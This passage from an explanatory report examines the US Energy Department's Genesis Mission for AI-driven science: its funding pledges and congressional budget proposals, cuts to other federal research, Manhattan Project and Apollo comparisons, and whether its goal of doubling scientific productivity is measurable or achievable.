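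Gil announced the $320 million at a House hearing on 10 December 2025, FedScoop reported. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that this included $30 million for Argonne to lead the work on AI models. DOE added a second round of research awards in October 2026 and also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, Graham reported.

The largest figure is the hardest to pin down. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, described federal agencies as having committed the money, but they could not create new funds by doing so. AIP's account of the July summit breaks down part of the total:

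- The Defense Department said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027.
- DOE was providing over $250 million for research awards.
- NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, estimated that his agency would contribute over $100 million in the next few years.

These amounts total about $1.85 billion, a little over a third of the $5 billion. The largest, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was for a fiscal year that had not begun and Congress had not funded. The department's 2026 money was already in its budget. Genesis may change what agencies do with such money, and some of it may pay for AI research they would have supported anyway. The $5 billion is best read as an estimate of how much federal work is, or soon will be, labeled as part of Genesis.

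### What Congress has offered

The White House wanted a separate office for some of this spending. DOE announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum on 20 November 2025, four days before the Genesis order. Adrian Cho, a reporter for *Science*, reported that researchers worried DOE would form the new office from parts of the Office of Science, which had an annual budget of $8.2 billion.

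For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the new office. Both chambers rejected the idea, according to Wilkinson. The House committee that writes spending bills asked DOE for a briefing on how much support Genesis would need in future. It also proposed $60 million for the Equinox and Lux supercomputers, AIP reported.

In November the Senate committee released a draft recommending a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. This is less than 40% of the White House figure, although the two don't cover exactly the same things. DOE could also spend less than the ceiling.

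Neither proposal was law when Wilkinson reported on 23 November. DOE and its laboratories were operating under a stopgap measure that held funding at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December. Lawmakers would have less than two weeks after their Thanksgiving break to agree on a full budget. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

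### Cuts to the rest of federal science

The administration asked for the Genesis money in a budget that would shrink much of American research. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) listed the main proposals for fiscal 2027:

| Agency or program | Proposed cut |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 54% |
| NASA's science directorate | 47% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 28% |
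| DOE's Office of Science | 13% |
| National Institutes of Health | 10% |

The research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration would get nothing. Within DOE, almost all of the proposed increase would go to nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration's budget would rise by 12%, while the rest of the department's would fall by 11%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*.

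The National Science Foundation's budget would drop from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. That cut is more than 16 times the $293 million that DOE offered in its Genesis research competition. The foundation has paid for decades of the research that led to modern AI. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told the publication that the competition was "a good thing to do", but he worried about the surrounding cuts.

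The Energy Sciences Coalition, a group that lobbies for DOE research, put the proposed cut to the Office of Science at $1.261 billion. It asked Congress to give the office $9.5 billion instead, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). Congress has shown little support for the cut, and the House committee proposed a 1% increase for the office, so most of the damage may never happen. Researchers still have to plan for a possible cut, and an agency that expects less money may hold back grants before Congress decides.

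### Did Genesis take money from physics?

In 2026, physicists began to complain that DOE was already paying for Genesis at their expense. Nuclear physicists have the best-documented case. Congress gave their program $866 million for fiscal 2026, a 5% increase and its highest funding ever. DOE nevertheless told researchers to expect cuts of about a third in most research budgets, according to *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a letter to Congress from leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics. They warned that the cuts would end funding for more than a third of university research groups.

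The division's leaders gave two reasons. They thought DOE was going too far in following Congress's request to give priority to running its nuclear physics facilities. They also pointed to "the lack of dedicated appropriations for the Genesis mission", which meant Genesis had to draw on budgets that Congress had approved for broader purposes.

DOE's figures support the first explanation more clearly than the second. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026), a presentation to physicists that May, showed that operating facilities took 57% of the nuclear physics budget, construction took 20%, and research got the remaining 23%, or about $199 million. Rameika, who runs the program, gave no dollar figure for Genesis, but she listed Genesis work that nuclear physicists were doing themselves, such as preparing datasets for AI models. Some of the money could therefore go to Genesis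 without leaving the nuclear physics budget, which would make it difficult to trace.

In March, DOE merged its nuclear physics and high energy physics offices. All the physicists Cho interviewed for *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026) expected DOE to squeeze their programs to help pay for Genesis. One of them, Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago, thought the merger itself happened because DOE had lost too many staff to support separate offices.

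In his November interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The physicists' letter is good evidence that DOE planned deep cuts to research grants, but it doesn't establish how much of the money went to Genesis. Both sides could be partly right. DOE could have paid for Genesis from accounts that Congress allows it to use for AI, without taking any money from nuclear physics grants, and still have left less money for other research.

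The competition for funds is likely to continue. Rameika's slides show that DOE has asked its science advisers to advise on how to prioritize the Office of Science's resources for AI and to draw up a ten-year plan for achieving the Genesis Mission. If Congress doesn't add money for that plan, DOE will have to find it in the same budget that pays for physics grants.

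## Does the Manhattan Project comparison hold, and can the mission double scientific productivity?

The Genesis order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. That comparison doesn't cover budget or workforce. Kratsios made a bolder claim about size, telling Fox News that Genesis was the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project", McKenzie reported.

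The comparison has some basis in history. According to the Federal Register text of the order, the national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, which set up a bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Wright based the comparison on mobilization, saying Genesis would call on the country's best minds and industries, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did. *Science: A New Golden Age*, a White House science office report, also presents Genesis as the successor to both programs, according to the consultancy Everglade.

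Some researchers see value in such a goal. In February 2026, the Department of Energy brought more than 400 leaders from universities and science philanthropies to a summit near Washington. The department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records repeated calls for a shared national vision like the Manhattan Project or the Space Race.

### Money and people

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service history (Stine, 2009). In their peak years, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP).

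American GDP is now more than $30 trillion, so the same share would be over $120 billion a year. If federal agencies spent the whole $5 billion they have pledged to Genesis in a single year, that would be less than 0.02% of GDP, about one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's share. This understates the resources available to Genesis, because the Manhattan Project had to build most of its sites. Genesis starts with existing laboratories and supercomputers, though the laboratories also have other work to do.

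In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" for the Manhattan Project while knowing almost nothing about the bomb. The project cost about 15 times its original estimate. Gil, by contrast, has to persuade lawmakers in public to support the Genesis Mission. He told Wilkinson, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress," and has given lawmakers demonstrations and technical help.

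The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building and running its plants. Gil oversees more than 40,000 scientists across the 17 laboratories, according to the think tank SCSP, but only some of them work on Genesis. DOE doesn't appear to have published a headcount for the mission. Even if all 40,000 worked on it, they would be about a third of the Manhattan Project's workforce, and the US population has more than doubled since 1944.

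### One bomb, 33 challenges

"The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in the summer of 2026. IFP supports Genesis but thinks DOE should choose a few priorities with measurable results and decide whether the challenges or the platform comes first. It acknowledged that this would be politically difficult, since some laboratories would gain more than others and members of Congress would defend their own labs. DOE has instead expanded its list of challenges from 26 to 33 and selected nearly 300 projects.

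The Manhattan Project also had a single chain of command under the Army. Genesis has something similar only inside DOE, where Gil said he met the 17 laboratory directors every week, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Outside the department, the mission relies on persuasion. The Institute for Law & AI called coordination between agencies "more aspirational", because the order gives specific tasks only to DOE and other agencies may need Congress to supply or redirect money. This slightly overstates the point, since the order does require participating agencies to use the platform, but no agency is required to participate, and companies join by choice.

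The earlier programs had clear tests of success. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Genesis has no such test for the whole mission, although some of its challenges come close. IFP notes that the grid challenge aims to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%, and another aims to halve planning and paperwork time at hazardous nuclear sites. The mission's most Apollo-like goal is to build the first fault-tolerant quantum computer useful for science.

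Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) prefer to compare Genesis with the work of Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 proposed the system of federal support for universities that shaped postwar American science. They argue that Bush had wartime urgency and the chance to create new institutions, whereas Genesis must reform old ones in peacetime. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project, they write, cannot substitute for that reform.

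A less flattering precedent from DOE's past is the energy research that the government funded heavily after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That effort had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and Stine writes that people generally regard it as less successful than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The task was harder partly because private buyers had to want the new energy technology, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. Genesis has the same difficulty with reactors, grid software and new materials, though not with its weapons work.

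The order's claim about ambition is therefore easier to defend than its claim about urgency. Doubling a country's scientific productivity is at least as ambitious as building an atomic bomb. Officials speak of an emergency, but Congress has so far funded Genesis like an ordinary program.

### Apollo and the early internet

Apollo is a somewhat better match, because it was a public, peacetime program that lasted more than a decade and responded to a foreign rival. Kratsios's claim about size is still hard to support in dollars. By Stine's figures, federal energy research averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars from 1975 to 1980, after Apollo had ended. That yearly average is more than all the federal pledges to Genesis combined. Kratsios's claim is more plausible if it refers to the number of agencies involved.

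Gil prefers to compare the mission to the internet. "For the first time ever we can imagine an internet of science," he said at the American Enterprise Institute in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The internet is a better comparison for the platform than the Manhattan Project, since the American Science Cloud links existing computers and data and becomes more useful as more institutions join. The internet also began with government money before companies and universities built on it.

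However, the internet grew partly because its technical standards were open and almost anyone could connect. DOE must vet users of the platform, protect companies' secrets and keep classified data separate. The early internet also had no deadline for transforming science, so its history is weak evidence of what Genesis can do in ten years.

### What does "double" mean?

DOE has stated its main goal in several ways. In its launch statement, it promised to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering. In June 2026, Gil applied the goal to "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). In his letter introducing the summit report, he mentions research productivity but not impact.

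These versions of the goal differ greatly in scope. Companies do most American research and development, so even a dramatic improvement at the national laboratories would barely change the national total. The research awards that DOE has announced are worth about $409 million over several years, which is 0.04% of the trillion dollars the country spends on research and development in one year. To reach the larger goal, Genesis would have to change how scientists work in places it doesn't fund.

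DOE does not appear to have published a definition of productivity, a starting value or yearly targets. Zhang reported that Gil, at a House hearing in December 2025, proposed to judge the mission by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models and whether scientists adopt them. All four measures could improve without any increase in discoveries.

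Participants at the February summit considered counts of papers and citations inadequate and wanted to measure impact, for example by tracking whether industry adopts new technology or how fast the national challenges advance. They didn't settle on a single measure, and some favored deliberately "fuzzy" ones that would be harder to game. Fuzzy measures can't show that scientific productivity has doubled, though they may be a sensible way to manage scientists. Participants also estimated that a discovery takes about 20 years to have an impact. If so, much of the benefit from Genesis research would arrive after the ten-year deadline.

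Doubling scientific productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, but the best-known estimate of the existing trend is a decline. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divided the growth of American economic productivity by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost. By this measure, research productivity had fallen by more than 5% a year since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. The economy kept growing because the country kept adding researchers.

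If research productivity kept falling by 5% a year, in ten years it would be about 60% of its present level. To double today's level, Genesis would have to raise productivity to 3.3 times what it would otherwise have been. But DOE could also mean double what productivity would have been without the mission. The department could then say it had met its goal with productivity only about 20% above today's level.

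Later research shows that the trend in research productivity depends heavily on how it is measured. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort et al., 2025) followed American companies' patents over 45 years and found that the number of patents per researcher rose. If DOE measured productivity by counting patents, the trend would already be in its favor.

### Why faster models may not be enough

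Gil told the December hearing that AI could already do some work 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. These figures describe particular tasks, usually calculations. A research project also includes slower work, which limits the overall gain.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this problem. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

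overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

When AI makes the tasks it handles ten times faster (*s* = 10), a project gets done twice as fast only if those tasks make up about 56% of the work. Even if AI did them instantly, they would have to make up at least half.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a project takes 100 days: 30 for calculation and analysis, 20 for preparing data and 50 for experiments.

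| What gets faster | Total days | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, 10 times | 73 | 1.4 times |
| Analysis, 10,000 times | 70 | 1.4 times |
| Analysis and data preparation, 10 times each | 55 | 1.8 times |
| The same, with experiments twice as fast | 30 | 3.3 times |

Making the analysis 10,000 times faster instead of ten times faster saves only three more days, while doubling the speed of the experiments saves 25. Genesis may therefore gain more from clean data, robotic laboratories and the staff to run them than from better AI models. Similarly, people at the DOE summit called the shortage of well-prepared data the biggest barrier to using AI, and thought that even with perfect AI, experiments and human judgment would still limit the pace of research. They also complained that scientists can wait one or two years for funding, a delay that better AI models would not shorten.

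The formula can be too pessimistic because it assumes that AI leaves the list of tasks unchanged. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins, sparing scientists many slow laboratory measurements. AI might also help researchers avoid experiments that would have failed. Experiments can also become much faster. Girishankar and Borges cite a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years.

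Large gains are therefore most likely in fields with plenty of good data and quick, cheap experiments, such as some kinds of materials science. They will be harder to achieve where researchers have to build a reactor or run a clinical trial.

### Early predictions, one year later

At the December 2025 hearing, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, said that Genesis could double research productivity but that the administration's cuts to science conflicted with this ambition, according to MeriTalk. CSIS expected some research programs to lose money to the platform. Gil denies diverting research funds, but he too says that the mission needs more money, so the first year largely bore out Ross's warning.

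**Data.** Before the August deadline, Girishankar and Borges of CSIS warned that laws, security rules and incompatible computer systems would make data hard to share. Universities also keep much of their own data. At the hearing, Gil said the answer was to prepare datasets "discipline by discipline and field by field". A year into the mission, he said a great deal of this work remained. CSIS was right about the difficulty, although the American Science Cloud has made some progress on shared access.

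**Staff.** CSIS also thought that DOE would struggle to hire AI specialists, because industry pays them far more and because budget cuts and departures had strained DOE's workforce. The mission relies mainly on fellowships and training to address this, and these will take years to produce experienced staff. Too little hiring information is public to judge CSIS's prediction.

**Energy costs.** Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told Gil that data centers had raised his own electricity bill. Gil pointed to new nuclear power and to a plan for fusion plants in the early 2030s, neither of which would lower bills soon. Public anger has since grown. At a 2026 budget hearing, Wright called opposition to AI a "very real" and growing risk, FedScoop reported. But the anger is about data centers in general, most of which are unrelated to Genesis, and doesn't show that the mission has raised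 anyone's bills.

**Privacy and partners.** House Democrats asked how DOE would protect sensitive data. Gil said DOE would restrict access to each model based on the data used to train it, and would build separate models for different fields. Few people could use the platform in the first year, so these safeguards were barely tested. Two Democrats also urged Gil not to rely on a select group of companies. He agreed, and the consortium has since grown to about 70 members.

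The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood thought the order redirected existing investment and implicitly gave basic science less priority. He was right that the order itself added no money, though Congress had already provided $265 million for related AI work in a July 2025 budget law. His prediction about basic science looks only partly right. DOE's challenges include particle physics and cosmology, but physicists now face cuts to their ordinary grants.

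Some summit participants worried that AI would produce many poor papers and weaken researchers' critical thinking. Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler had addressed part of this concern in *Science* in November 2025, arguing that scientists using AI must publish their data, methods and code so that others can check the results. Genesis can't always meet that standard, since some of its work is classified or belongs to companies.

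Supporters have mostly cited competition with China and what AI might make possible. Babin (2025), the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said that Genesis had come at "a pivotal moment". In a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), House members predicted that over the next decade Genesis would open new routes to fusion energy and reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. The first year was too short to test those predictions, but the response to DOE's first competition showed that researchers wanted to take part.

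### Who would get the credit?

Even if American science became twice as productive by 2035, it would be hard to tell how much Genesis had contributed. IFP points out that private companies lead in AI for science and often have more money, computing power and specialists than federal laboratories. AlphaFold's developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry before the mission existed. Start-ups such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are building automated laboratories with private capital. Scientists can use commercial AI without an account on the mission's platform, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

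The mission could also get too little credit. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that began at Brookhaven, a DOE laboratory. If Genesis produces similar datasets, private companies could use them to make discoveries that never appear in the mission's own results.

The before-and-after measurements that DOE should get from many research teams can show whether AI helped, but not whether the platform did, because the same scientists with an ordinary commercial AI subscription might have done just as well. The platform also gives researchers access to commercial models, so a discovery made on it could be due more to an AI company's work than to DOE's.
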